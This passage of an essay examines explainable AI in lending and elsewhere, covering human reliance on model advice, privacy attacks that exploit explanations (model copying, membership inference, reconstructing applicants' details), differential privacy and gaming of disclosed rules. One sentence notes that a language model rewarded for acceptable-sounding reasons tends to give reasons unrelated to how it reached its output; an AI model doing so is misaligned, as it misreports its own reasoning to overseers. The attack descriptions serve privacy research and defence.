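Reliability is also harder to establish in lending than in screening. A health service can follow up a sample of the people its model cleared and find out whether they were ill. A lender that refuses an applicant never learns whether she would have repaid, so it can measure its model's errors among the people it approved but not directly among those it refused. It could find out by approving some of those applicants at random, but that would cost money. Unless it does, its claim that the model is reliable is weakest for the people who have a complaint.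 London, Durán and Jongsma, and Krishnan therefore have a stronger case in medicine than in lending, because patients and doctors want the same thing and it usually becomes clear whether the model was right.

### Model accuracy and decision accuracy

Buijsman accepts, for the sake of argument, that only outcomes matter. He replies that the accuracy of the final decision can differ from the model's accuracy. In high-stakes settings, a person usually decides after seeing the model's output and may ignore good advice or accept bad advice.

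This could cancel out the advantage in the screening example. Suppose doctors cannot check the opaque model's alarms and wrongly dismiss 6% of the correct ones. They would catch 893 of the 1,000 people who are ill. If they can check the interpretable model's alarms and dismiss none of the correct ones, they would catch 900, so the less accurate model would give better results.

The experiments Buijsman uses to show that this happens vary in strength. In one, by Schemmer and colleagues (2023), people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, saw advice from a system that was 86% accurate, and could then change their answers. They were right 55.5% of the time before the advice and 53.9% after it. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time.

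These figures are hard to reconcile. A review is either deceptive or not, so whenever a person and the system disagree, one of them is right. If people switched in 28% of disagreements, and did so equally often whether the system was right or wrong, their accuracy afterwards would be

55.5% + 0.28 × (system's accuracy − 55.5%)

If the system is 86% accurate, this gives 64%, a substantial improvement. If it is 50% accurate, this gives 54.0%, almost exactly what Buijsman reports. Most likely, the participants saw a selection of reviews on which the system was right only about half the time. If so, they were sensible to distrust it, and the experiment is poor evidence that people fail to use good advice.

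A study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua (2022) supports Buijsman better. In it, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with help from AI. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate did worse than those whose system was 75% accurate. They also spent less time and clicked less, which suggests they had stopped paying attention. Experience helped recruiters who had the weaker system but hurt those who had the better one, because experienced recruiters were more likely to trust their own judgement. So one employee can trust a system too much while another trusts the same system too little.

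People also adjust poorly to what they learn about a system's accuracy. Yin and colleagues (2019) found that people who believed a model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, compared with 75% for people who believed it was 60% accurate.

In a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, GPT-4 improved the consultants' work on product ideas by 40%. But on a business problem where GPT-4 lacked some of the context, consultants who used it did 23% worse than those who didn't, and a brief training session made the loss larger. These numbers may not hold for newer models, but people could still misjudge which tasks those models do badly.

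If recruiters make an accurate system's decisions worse, someone who cares only about outcomes could argue that the system should decide alone. Buijsman's studies don't rule this out. His better argument against it is that institutions find and fix mistakes partly because people challenge the reasoning behind decisions, and a model that produces only an answer gives them little to challenge. A model that starts out more accurate could fall behind over the years if nobody can work out why it goes wrong.

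### Whether explanations improve decisions

Buijsman's argument favours explainability only if explanations help people use models well, and most of the evidence he cites is discouraging. When researchers showed people feature attributions or counterfactuals along with a model's output, their decisions improved little or not at all, and the explanations did not help them predict what the model would do with new cases. Buijsman counts these results against Krishnan's third reply, since telling people which facts mattered did not help them decide when to follow the model.

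He argues that these explanations never gave people any real understanding, so the experiments don't show that understanding is useless. This is fair, but it leaves his case resting on a benefit that current methods seldom deliver. (Some of those methods are also unfaithful to the model, though even a faithful explanation may not help a busy loan officer.)

There are some exceptions. In experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) and de Jong and colleagues (2025), explanations reduced blind trust and improved performance when they were designed to make the system's answer easier to check. Spatola (2024) gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot that showed some of them only its answers and others its explanations as well. When the chatbot got worse partway through, people who had seen only answers kept relying on it as much as before.

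Explanations seem to help most when checking one takes less effort than redoing the task. A loan officer can compare "The file shows a missed payment in March" with a bank statement, but she can check little in "The model gave payment history a weight of −3.5." The list of facts that the refused applicant needs may therefore help the officer too, and a lender can supply it whichever model it uses.

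### A different role for AI

Buijsman grants that there is no outcome-based argument against an opaque system that leads to better results even after human errors. But he also gives weight to people's ability to contest decisions and shape their own lives, so he proposes that institutions may use opaque models in ways that let a person explain the final decision without referring to the model.

He gives three examples. When a patient may have sepsis, a system can suggest which tests would reduce the doctor's uncertainty, without saying whether the patient has it. The doctor then uses the test results to explain the diagnosis. In a Swedish breast-screening trial, one radiologist and an AI system examined each scan independently, instead of the usual two radiologists, and either could send a woman for further tests. This saved work and found more cancers. A health insurer uses AI to approve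 straightforward claims automatically. Employees assess the rest without AI advice, so every rejection comes from a person who can give reasons for it.

The refused applicant's lender could copy the insurer by using an opaque model only to approve the safest applicants. A loan officer would decide about everyone else using the scorecard, without seeing the model's output. The applicant could then get a true and complete explanation of her refusal.

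This is a good arrangement, but it has drawbacks. The lender gives up the model's accuracy in the difficult cases, where it might help most. The officer also knows that she sees only applicants the model did not approve, which may make her more suspicious of them. In some decisions, the human explanation still leaves out the model's role. If the AI in the screening trial misses a tumour that a second radiologist would have noticed, the woman goes home partly because of the AI, but the remaining radiologist can only explain why he saw nothing. Buijsman's approach works best when the model can only help the person affected and somebody examines every unfavourable decision from scratch.

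### What people prefer

The public doesn't consistently put either interpretability or accuracy first. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,475 people across seven studies. People liked interpretability in general and thought it mattered more when stakes were high or resources scarce. But when they had to choose between the two, they put accuracy first under those same conditions.

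People who have time to deliberate seem to weigh accuracy and explainability differently depending on the decision. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer et al., 2021) reports on two citizens' juries in the United Kingdom, each with 18 members who met for five days. The jurors favoured accuracy in the healthcare scenarios. In the other scenarios, they valued explainability as much as accuracy or more, because they thought explanations would help people improve their prospects and help others find bias. Thirty-six people are too few to represent a country, but their distinction fits the difference between a patient, who mainly wants the right diagnosis, and a job applicant, who also wants to know what to do next.

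These studies asked people to imagine AI systems. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI* describes an experiment with a private American lender in which online participants acted as loan officers and allocated real $10,000 loans. Some received a fixed bonus of $0.50, while others received $1.00 if the borrower repaid. Before deciding, participants could choose whether to see an AI prediction and whether to see an explanation of it.

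Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to look at the prediction but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation, especially when the experimenters described it as a check on sensitive characteristics. The explanation could reveal that race and gender had raised a borrower's estimated risk, and people who saw this were more likely to divide the loans equally. Some participants apparently preferred to profit from the prediction without finding out whether race and gender had affected it. Outside observers penalized participants who accepted biased recommendations, and the penalties were 51% higher for those who had avoided the explanation.

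A second experiment measured how much people would pay for an explanation when they had no reason to avoid it. Participants received private information that made the explanation more useful, yet the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. After a short tutorial on combining the information with the explanation, the amount rose by 23.7%. People can therefore undervalue explanations simply because they don't know how to use them.

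The loan officers' choices are poor evidence of what borrowers want, because the borrowers were the ones harmed by the officers' ignorance, but they are better evidence of what lenders will do if the law lets them decide. A lender that says its customers prefer accuracy may be right, but it also has a financial reason not to look at how its model works.

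## How do explanations expose private data?

A lender that doesn't want to look closely at its model can cite other people's privacy as a more respectable reason for saying little about it. Under European law, a court or regulator must weigh that privacy interest when an explanation would reveal protected data about third parties. The outcome should depend on how much the explanation reveals beyond the decision itself and who gets to see it.

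An observer who knows the scorecard and hears that the lender refused the applicant can conclude only that she scored below 6. Even her exact score of 4 would fit many people, such as someone who earns €10,000, has missed no payments and has lived at the same address for two years. But if the observer also sees her attributions of −2, −3 and −1, and knows which reference applicant the lender used, only one set of details fits.

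Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK* (the title is short for "systematisation of knowledge"), compare 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. The attacks cause three kinds of harm:

- *Model extraction* means rebuilding a close copy of a model from the answers it gives. It mainly harms the company that owns the model.
- *Membership inference* means working out whether a developer used a given person's record to train a model. It harms the people in the training data.
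- *Reconstruction* means recovering someone's private details from an explanation. The victim is often the person who asked for the explanation, and she need not be in the training data at all.

Many of these attacks work to some extent without explanations, so Oksuz and colleagues recommend comparing each attack with what the same attacker could do using only the model's decisions. Few of the studies make that comparison cleanly, and the headline figures often overstate how much the explanation helped.

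### Copying the model

The gradient of a model lists how fast the output changes as each input rises. For the scorecard it is (2, −3, 1), because the score goes up by 2 for each extra €10,000 of income, down by 3 for each missed payment and up by 1 for each year at the address. These numbers are also the scorecard's weights, so an explanation service that returned the gradient would reveal all the weights in a single answer. Someone who could see only scores would need at least three applications to work them out, and someone who could see only approvals and refusals would usually need many more.

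Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, measured this advantage for image classifiers by counting how many of the original models' answers a copy needed for training. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, a copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 answers that included gradients, compared with 1,000 answers that gave only the digit. A digit is one of ten possibilities, whereas a gradient contains a number for each of the image's 784 pixels. For two larger networks that classify photographs, gradients reduced the number of answers needed only about tenfold. Smoothing the gradients, as some explanation tools do to make them easier to read, made practically no difference to the copying.

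Counterfactuals are a more realistic risk than gradients, which few lenders would send to a customer. Each counterfactual shows roughly where refusals turn into approvals. The applicant would get exactly the pass mark of 6 with either an income of €30,000 or two more years at her address. Three well-chosen points like these would reveal how the weights compare with one another. In one attack that Oksuz and colleagues describe, a copy trained on counterfactuals agreed with the original model about 93% of the time after 1,000 queries. Offering several varied counterfactuals made copying easier, but variety also makes counterfactuals useful to applicants.

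The risk of extraction, or copying the model, is by itself a weak privacy argument for refusing to explain. Nobody can work out a customer's record from the scorecard's three weights. A copy of a complex model could help an outsider mount other attacks, but Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, consider copying unavoidable for any model that people can query and are more concerned about the training data.

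### Working out who was in the training data

Whether someone's record is in a training set can be sensitive information. If a clinic trains a model only on patients with an addiction, anyone who learns that a man's record was included learns his diagnosis. Being in an ordinary lender's training set may reveal only that someone once had a loan there.

A counterfactual explanation, which shows what change would have led to a different decision, can reveal whether a person's record was in the training data. A model tends to fit the records it trained on more closely than new ones, and training pushes the boundary between approval and refusal away from them. A person in the training data may therefore need a larger change to get a different decision. *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel, 2022) presents an attack that compares the size of this change with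 the size expected for someone outside the training data. The attack needs only one counterfactual per person.

The attack worked best on home-equity loan data, where it identified 5.13% of the people in the training data while wrongly flagging 1% of the people who were not. Random guessing would have identified 1%. On census and hospital data, most results were close to chance.

An attack that finds only one member in twenty can still do harm, because an attacker doesn't need to find everybody. Suppose an attack identifies 10 of 1,000 members with certainty and guesses about the other 990 and about 1,000 outsiders. It will be right 50.25% of the time, barely better than chance, but it will have exposed ten people. An attack that flags 60% of members and 40% of outsiders will be right 60% of the time, but its results will be unreliable for any particular person. Researchers therefore now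 measure how many members an attack finds when it wrongly flags very few outsiders.

The risk depends on how many outsiders the attacker has to consider, as well as on the false-positive rate. With 1,000 members and 1,000 outsiders, the home-loan attack would flag about 51 members and 10 outsiders, so about five in six of the people flagged would be members. With 1,000 members and 100,000 outsiders, it would flag the same 51 members and about 1,000 outsiders, so only about one in twenty would be members. The attack is therefore much more dangerous when the attacker already has a short list of likely borrowers than when they start with a list of the general public.

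The attack behind the 5.13% result worked only in reverse, by treating people who needed *smaller* changes as members. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest this happened because the explanation method uses a generative model to create counterfactuals, and such models tend to produce records close to those they trained on. An attacker would have to know this in advance to guess in the right direction.

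*Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (Babaei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) retested the attack with other ways of generating counterfactuals, and in most settings it did no better than chance. The paper also tested a new attack for someone who cannot query the model but has collected counterfactuals that a company sent to its customers. On a set of about 6,000 criminal-justice records, the new attack ranked a member above an outsider between 60% and 69% of the time, against 50% for guessing. On three larger datasets, the figure was between 49% and 53%. Most of the risk seems to be in small datasets, probably because a model memorises more when it learns from fewer records.

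Some tools pose a more obvious danger by giving one customer another customer's data. One method that Babaei and colleagues tested finds a real training record with the desired outcome and returns it as the counterfactual. On detailed income data, each of its answers matched almost exactly one training record, so the recipient would get a copy of somebody's record. Methods that start from the applicant's own details and adjust them almost never produced a match, so a lender can avoid this risk by choosing one of them.

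Attributions reveal less consistently whether a record was in the training data. Shokri and colleagues reasoned that gradients are larger near the decision boundary, where a small change can alter the decision, and that training records tend to lie further away. Their attack succeeded on shopping and hospital-stay data with hundreds or thousands of inputs, where the models had badly overfitted. One model classified about 98% of its training records correctly but only 52% of new ones. The attack failed on census data, where the model was equally accurate on both.

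The same attack did no better than guessing against LIME, the method that fits a simple rule to altered copies of an application. Shokri and colleagues did not recommend LIME on that basis. It relies partly on artificial applications unlike anything in the training data, so it may be safe because it misses what the model has memorised. Oksuz and colleagues report a later attack on image models that did succeed using LIME, as well as SHAP and five other methods. It identified between 2.2% and 3.7% of the images used in training while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of other images. Much of the improvement came from a better attack procedure rather than from the explanations, since a version without any explanations also beat earlier attacks.

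### Recovering details from an explanation report

For the scorecard, reconstruction takes one line of arithmetic. Anyone who knows the weights and the reference applicant can run the attribution formula backwards:

applicant's value = reference value + attribution ÷ weight

| Input | Reference | Attribution | Weight | Recovered value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (€10,000s) | 3 | −2 | 2 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
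| Missed payments | 0 | −3 | −3 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Years at address | 4 | −1 | 1 | 4 − 1 = 3 |

The letter contained no incomes or dates, but its reader now has all three of her details.

This exact recovery depends on the rule being additive. A model that uses coarse categories can reveal only coarse facts about a person. The lender's more complex model, in which a missed payment and a short stay interact, treats one year at an address the same as four, so its attributions would reveal that she has a missed payment and a fairly recent address, but not how recent.

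With more complicated models, an attacker can submit invented applications to learn how attributions relate to inputs, then use that relationship to infer the inputs behind somebody else's report. Luo, Jiang and Xiao showed this on three leading commercial machine-learning platforms in *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values* (2024). According to Oksuz and colleagues, neural networks were generally the most vulnerable, and the easiest inputs to recover were those that mattered most to a decision, which are also the ones a person most needs to see in an explanation.

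Leaving a sensitive trait out of a model's inputs does not fully keep it private either. Oksuz and colleagues describe experiments by Vasisht Duddu and Antoine Boutet in which explanations helped to reveal race or sex even though neither was an input to the model. Other inputs were correlated with the trait, and attributions differed between groups.

The letter harms the applicant if a thief copies it from the lender's archive, or if she forwards it to a landlord without realising how much it contains. Reading it herself does her no harm, since she already knows what she earns. The lender should therefore protect explanation reports as carefully as it protects the applications. Limiting how often people can query the model would not help, because an attacker may need only one stolen report.

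### Who bears the cost

Some explanations consist of training records. To explain why a model refused someone, the system returns the past cases in the training data that most influenced the result. Shokri and colleagues tested one such method on a simple model by requesting an explanation of the model's prediction for each training record and checking whether the explanation included that record. If it did, anyone who already had the record would know for certain that it was in the training data.

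| Data and group | Share of records | Exposed when the system returns one record | Exposed when it returns five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, everyone | 100% | 33% | 63% |
| Hospital, children under 10 | 0.2% | 61% | 100% |
| Hospital, African American patients | 19% | 36% | 66% |
| Census, everyone | 100% | 10% | 21% |
| Census, Asian and Pacific Islander people | 3% | 21% | 40% |
| Census, Black people | 10% | 9% | 16% |
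| Census, people under 20 | 5% | 0% | 1% |

An unusual record influences the model more because there are few similar ones to learn from, so the model comes close to memorising it. The explanation method then identifies that record as important. But belonging to a small group does not by itself make a record influential. The model trained on the census data predicted whether somebody earned more than $50,000, and almost nobody under 20 did. It could learn that from the group as a whole without relying on any one young person's record.

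Shokri and colleagues call these findings preliminary. The hospital experiments used 2,000 training records at a time, so the figure for young children is based on about four children in each run, and the difference for African American patients is only three percentage points. The finding about outliers is better supported than any claim about a particular ethnic group, although people from small minorities will often be outliers.

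If the pattern holds, the exposure is unfair in two ways. Explanations are meant partly to protect minorities from biased decisions, but these explanations would expose minorities more than other people. The people exposed may also get nothing in return, because the explanation goes to a new applicant but reveals a past customer's record. Both problems would remain even if the average rate of exposure were low.

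The lender's method fairly clearly fails Vredenburgh's test, which is that nobody could reasonably reject the arrangement. A past customer with an unusual record could reasonably reject an explanation that displays it when a list of facts about the new applicant would serve the same purpose. That objection would be weaker if the only way to find a serious error were to let a regulator examine the training records in confidence. Keeping the method but withholding explanations from applicants who resemble outliers would be no fairer, since those applicants may have the most reason to suspect a mistake. The lender should therefore stop using the method in all applicants' letters.

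### Differential privacy

The methods so far avoid particular attacks. Differential privacy instead limits what *any* attack can learn about one person's record. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one person's record is in only one of them, and let M be a procedure with some randomness in it, such as training a model or writing an explanation. M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

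Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S]

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. When ε is 0.1, including someone's record can make any result at most about 1.1 times as likely. When ε is 1, the factor is about 2.7, and when ε is 10, it is about 22,000, which is almost no protection. A common looser version adds a tiny probability, δ, to this limit.

Pawelczyk and colleagues turn this into a limit on membership inference. If the procedure that generates counterfactuals satisfies the inequality, no attacker's accuracy, averaged over members and outsiders, can exceed

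½ + (1 − e^−ε) ÷ 2

The ceiling on an attack's success is 55% when ε is 0.1, 82% when ε is 1 and 97.5% when ε is 3. Real attacks may fall well below these ceilings. Still, a company that advertises differential privacy without giving its ε tells its customers very little about how well their data is protected.

The protection comes from random noise, which can make an explanation misleading. Suppose the lender adds −1.5, 1 and 0.5 to the applicant's attributions of −2, −3 and −1. She receives −3.5, −2 and −0.5, so income appears to be the main reason for the refusal instead of the missed payment, which she may never check. If the lender drew fresh noise each time she asked, she or an attacker could average the answers to get closer to the original attributions.

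A lender can instead add the noise during training. Any explanation calculated only from the resulting model and the applicant's own details then gives the people in the training data the same privacy guarantee. The guarantee doesn't cover the applicant, so a stranger could still recover her details from her report. The noise also makes the model less accurate, so she may get a worse decision even if the explanation is faithful to the model.

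In *Explanations Leak*, Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues measured both effects in February 2026. One of their models used brain recordings to predict whether a person's eyes were open. It was 96% accurate after ordinary training, 90% with ε at 10 and 82% with ε at 1. The accuracy of a model that located people inside buildings fell from 100% to 40% with ε at 1. The quality of the counterfactuals, judged by how few and how small their changes were, stayed largely stable.

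Counterfactuals also helped the attacker infer membership. For the brain-recording model, they raised the attack's accuracy from 58% to 77% without differential privacy, and from 27% to 79% with differential privacy at ε = 3. Ezzeddine and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals can substantially undermine the protection differential privacy provides.

This result should be read cautiously for two reasons. An attacker who is right only 27% of the time about a yes-or-no question could reverse every guess and be right 73% of the time, so the low starting figure is poor evidence that the records were well protected. More importantly, the study made its counterfactuals with a method that borrows values from real training records. The noise was added while training the model, so the guarantee never covered those records. The experiment is a good warning to companies that add an unprotected explanation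 tool to a protected model, but it doesn't show that differential privacy fails where it applies.

Less formal defences may preserve more of an explanation's usefulness. *DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 explanation methods on image models. It added noise matched to how sensitive each explanation was, capped extreme values and hid some values. These measures reduced membership leakage by 46.5% to 95%, and the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. In the scorecard letter, a cap might mean reporting the missed payment as "−2 or worse".

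These defences are not guaranteed to stop future attacks, and Ben Hmida and colleagues found that common methods leaked up to 74.9% more than earlier work had reported. A defence against one harm may also fail to prevent another. In a study that Oksuz and colleagues cite, altering explanations to prevent attackers from copying a model changed the copy's accuracy by less than one percentage point. Another defence disguised a model's confidence scores but not its explanations, so attackers used the explanations instead.

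### Matching the explanation to the recipient

Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no type of explanation is always unsafe and no defence always works. They classify attacks by how the attacker gets the explanation. This is more useful to a lender than a ranking of methods because each route needs a different safeguard.

| Route | Example | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| The lender sends the attacker an explanation on request | Someone submits hundreds of invented applications | Less detailed explanations, identity checks, limits on requests |
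| The attacker works one out from the model's answers | Someone changes one detail at a time in an online eligibility checker | Less precise scores, limits on requests |
| The attacker gets another person's explanation | A thief copies the lender's archive of letters | Encryption, access controls, early deletion |
| The attacker has inside access | A contractor uses measurements meant for debugging | Restricted access, logs of who saw what |
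| The lender publishes a simplified version of the whole model | Anyone can download it and study it indefinitely | Privacy tests before publication |

The eligibility checker makes it harder to protect privacy by refusing explanations. An outsider who can see how the score changes with each input can construct an attribution without the lender's help. Withholding explanations would keep a refused applicant from learning why she was turned down, but a determined attacker might need only a little more effort.

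Attacks keep improving, and a company cannot take back what it has disclosed. This is a good reason not to publish gradients, raw training records or a simplified model that nobody has tested for leaks. One study in the survey found that a simplified public model can expose more about membership than the original. The same concern is a much weaker reason to withhold the letter that the refused applicant needs. That letter lists the facts the lender used about her and the score of 7 she would have received without the missed payment. It contains only her own data and a little information about the rule. An auditor may need far more, but can examine it on the lender's premises under a duty of confidentiality.

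The exceptions are likely to involve small or very sensitive datasets. A clinic that trained a model on 300 patients with a rare disease might reasonably refuse to send strangers detailed counterfactuals, particularly if it offers them a human review instead. The general claim that explanations leak data is too vague for a court to weigh, so a company that makes this argument should have to say whose data is at risk, from whom, and how many people an attack would find at a low false-positive rate with and without the explanation.

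### Testing for discrimination

Privacy can also obstruct accountability by leaving investigators with too little data. To find out whether a lender refuses members of a religious minority more often, somebody has to know which applicants belong to it. A lender that never records religion protects its customers from misuse of that information, but it can't compare approval rates between religious groups. European data protection law gives special protection to data about religion, ethnicity and health, which makes it harder to collect for such a test.

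A model that never receives applicants' religion can still be unfair, because a postcode or a first name can stand in for it. Duddu and Boutet's experiments show how much correlated inputs can reveal about a trait that the model was not given. An investigator can submit pairs of invented applications that differ only in a name, without risking anyone's privacy. But these pairs test only the stand-ins she has thought of. She needs real applicants' data to measure the combined effect of all the stand-ins on those applicants.

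A sensible compromise is to let applicants volunteer the information to an independent body that keeps it from the lender and publishes only approval rates by group. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a claim without revealing the data behind it, may reduce what the lender has to hand over. The published rates could still expose people in small groups, so the body might add noise to them. With ε at 0.5, the standard way of making a count differentially private changes it by 2 on average. If the lender approved 600 of 1,000 applicants from a large group, the published rate would barely move from 60%. If it approved 6 of 10 from a small group, the published rate could easily be 40% or 80%, and nobody could tell from it whether the lender had treated them fairly. Combining several years of decisions would help, but people in the smallest groups would wait longest for the evidence.

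## What else can disclosure damage?

A lender that has protected its customers' data may still want to keep its scorecard secret, because applicants who know how it works can cheat and competitors can copy the scorecard. Experts who have to explain their decisions may also start choosing whatever is easiest to defend, and people may accept a bad decision because they received a good explanation.

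### Gaming

The refused applicant has lived at her address for three years and scores 4. If she knew the formula, she could claim five years and score 4 − 3 + 5 = 6, which is enough for the loan, without being any more able to repay it.

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, analyse this as a game. The institution publishes a rule f, which gives +1 to people it accepts and −1 to people it refuses. A person whose true details are x then presents whatever details y maximise

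f(y) − c(x, y)

where c(x, y) is the cost of making x look like y. Going from refusal to acceptance is worth 2, so she will change her details if the cheapest change that gets her accepted costs less than 2. In their opening example, the number of books in a family's home predicts how well a child does at school. If schools selected pupils on that basis, parents could fill the attic with books nobody reads.

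Hardt and colleagues would rather design a rule that allows for gaming in advance than rely on secrecy, which they do not consider a robust defence because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from past decisions. Secrecy also favours applicants who can afford a well-informed adviser.

Suppose scores are whole numbers and the trouble of faking documents for each false year at an address counts as 0.8. Two false years, at 1.6, are worth the trouble, but three, at 2.4, are not. If the pass mark is 6, people with true scores of 4 or 5 will lie and get loans. If the lender raises it to 8, someone with a true score of 5 would need three false years and won't bother, while someone with a true score of 6 needs only two, so everyone gets the decision their true score warrants.

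Hardt and colleagues proved that an institution can get arbitrarily close to the best achievable accuracy if how hard it is for people to change their details follows a fairly simple pattern, for instance if any given set of details is equally hard to reach from every starting point. Without such a pattern, even finding a nearly optimal rule can be computationally intractable. They also tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming. They accept that in some cases an institution may still need secrecy to classify people well.

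The higher pass mark pushes honest people to lie. Once the applicant with the false missed payment has corrected her record, her true score is 7, but the lender would still refuse her unless she exaggerated her time at her address. The game measures only the institution's accuracy, so it leaves out this burden on applicants. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2019), Smitha Milli and colleagues proved that, in their model, whenever an institution gains by making its rule stricter, the people who deserve acceptance bear a heavier burden. Disadvantaged groups can suffer most, since they may find the stricter rule harder to meet.

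Checking the documents would often be better. If the lender asked for utility bills and this raised the cost of each false year above 2, nobody would lie and the pass mark could stay at 6. This would also do some social harm, because some honest tenants have no bills in their own name, but probably less.

Hardt and colleagues' game also assumes that people can change how they look but not what they are, while real applicants can change both. Someone who learns that a missed payment lowers her score by three points may set up automatic payments and become a safer borrower, which is good for her and the lender. Publishing an input can encourage improvement if the input helps to cause repayment, but gaming if it only tends to accompany repayment. John Miller, Milli and Moritz Hardt later showed that designing a rule to encourage improvement requires solving a problem about cause and effect.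 A lender that knows only which facts predict repayment therefore doesn't know whether publishing them will encourage improvement or gaming.

Disclosing a rule can lead people to make honest changes that help nobody. Suppose a tenant turns down a better job in another city because she wants to reach five years at her address. The rule has made her life worse and may have made her a riskier borrower. *Transparency as Manipulation?* describes a subtler version of this problem. Disclosing an algorithm can set a standard of normal behaviour and justify it with a scientific-sounding story, so that people adopt the standard without much thought. This resembles Pamuk's worry that counterfactuals make people dependent on whoever issues them. Secrecy wouldn't help the tenant, because a rule she had never heard of could still count her move against her. She needs the lender to justify counting years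 at an address at all.

In *The Algorithm Game* (2018), the legal scholars Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky treat gaming and the institution's countermoves as a continuing contest. Laws shape this contest, with mixed effects on accuracy, fairness, efficiency and autonomy, so an institution can't justify secrecy just by showing that people would game its rule. Gaming can even make an outcome fairer. If the Finnish applicant had learned how the score worked and declared himself a Swedish speaker, he would have gamed it, but a loan would have been fairer than the refusal.

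The argument for secrecy is therefore strongest for inputs that people can fake with little effort, that nobody can easily check, and that don't cause the outcome. A tax office has a good reason not to publish the exact deduction size that triggers an audit. A lender has a much weaker reason to hide how missed payments affect its decisions, because it learns about those payments from other lenders rather than from the applicant.

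### Expert judgement

In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill questioned whether openness builds trust. She argued that people who know that everything they write will become public may be less truthful, and that "evasive and uninformative statements may substitute for truth-telling". For example, a head teacher who expects a pupil's parents to read a reference will probably write a bland one.

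Another philosopher, C. Thi Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, thinks that the damage can go beyond what experts say and change what they do. His argument has four steps:

1. Transparency towards the public requires experts to justify their actions to non-experts.
2. Non-experts cannot grasp many of the experts' actual reasons.
3. Experts therefore come under pressure to offer reasons that non-experts can grasp.
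4. This pressure distorts, to varying degrees, how experts act and communicate.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Nguyen supports that step with examples such as an experienced paediatrician, who can tell at a glance that a baby needs urgent help by combining impressions of skin tone, movement and eye contact. If she could act only on reasons she could explain, she would have to work like a beginner.

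Under light supervision, she might act on her instinct and invent a reason for the paperwork, which is the deception O'Neill had in mind. If someone can check the paperwork, she may limit herself to treatments she can justify to an outsider. In the worst case, experts adopt the outsider's measure as their own goal. Nguyen takes an example from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, who studied the US State Department's reports on human trafficking. The reports rated countries by how many sex traffickers they arrested and convicted. A country that reduced trafficking by reducing poverty would have fewer traffickers to convict, so it would get a worse rating.

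Nguyen would keep transparency, which he thinks also exposes bias and corruption. The difficulty he sees is that outsiders often can't tell an expert with subtle reasons from a corrupt one. He considers transparency to other experts less intrusive, but it won't satisfy anyone who distrusts the whole profession.

His main cases concern published measures, such as conviction counts and charities' overheads, which institutions then compete to improve. A letter to one refused borrower creates no such competition. His argument also applies only where there is expertise to protect. Zerilli and colleagues quote an account in which some human credit checkers decide largely by how much they like the applicant. Demanding explicit reasons would do little harm to such judgements.

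A scoring model calculates the same score whether or not anyone will read about it, so publication cannot inhibit it as it might inhibit a doctor. Publication can still inhibit the people who build and use the model. A good loan officer might want to make an exception for an applicant who missed a payment because she was unconscious in hospital, but a low score is easier to defend to a supervisor than a belief that she was telling the truth. If the lender audits every departure from the score and never audits agreement with it, the officer will learn to agree. Developers may similarly drop an input that predicts well because customers would find it baffling. That might reduce accuracy for no good reason, or it might remove an input that the developers could not defend either.

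Language models raise a problem similar to O'Neill's. If a developer rewards a model for giving reasons people find acceptable, the model will tend to give such reasons even when they had little to do with its output.

Nguyen himself thinks transparency is especially justified for COMPAS, which American courts use to predict reoffending, because mistakes can do serious harm and the developers' expertise is incomplete. They had to decide whether to use data about defendants' social and economic position, which makes predictions more accurate but seems to violate equality before the law. Knowing how to build either version gives machine-learning experts no special authority on which is fair. By the same reasoning, a lender can leave the choice of a credit model's algorithm to specialists, but should explain publicly why the model counts a person's address.

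### Commercial secrecy

Companies also argue that disclosure takes away the reward for building good models. Suppose a company spends €5 million on a credit model and a rival could reproduce the published version for €100,000. The rival could charge less, the company might never recover its costs, and neither would have much reason to pay for the next improvement. Patent law addresses this by giving inventors a period of exclusive use in return for publication. Trade secret law protects information only while it stays secret, so forcing a company to publish permanently ends the protection.

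This is a good argument for keeping the model from rivals, but a much weaker one for keeping information from the people the company judges. Every lender already knows that missed payments matter, so a rival would gain almost nothing from a letter telling an applicant that she was refused a loan because her file shows a missed payment. The argument also assumes that the public eventually benefits from better models, but the public gets no such benefit when a company uses secrecy to hide a fault.

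The case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York State, shows how secrecy can do harm. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler reported in 2017 that the parole board refused to release him despite his excellent record of rehabilitation, and that he blamed a high COMPAS score. He found that an official had answered one of the questions about him incorrectly. But the company kept the weights secret, so he could not show how much the mistake had mattered, whereas the scorecard applicant could do so in one line of arithmetic.

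Rodríguez could not take his case to a competing parole board. A state with this kind of power owes people reasons, and it still owes them when it buys its decisions from a company that won't reveal how they are made. The company is free not to sell to governments. In 2017, a federal judge in Texas made a similar point about secret performance scores for Houston's teachers, saying that if the scores denied teachers due process, the remedy was to stop using them, and the company could keep its secret.

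Governments might lose some good suppliers by requiring disclosure. How much that matters depends on what they could use instead. Rudin's three-condition alternative to COMPAS, for example, made mistakes at similar rates.

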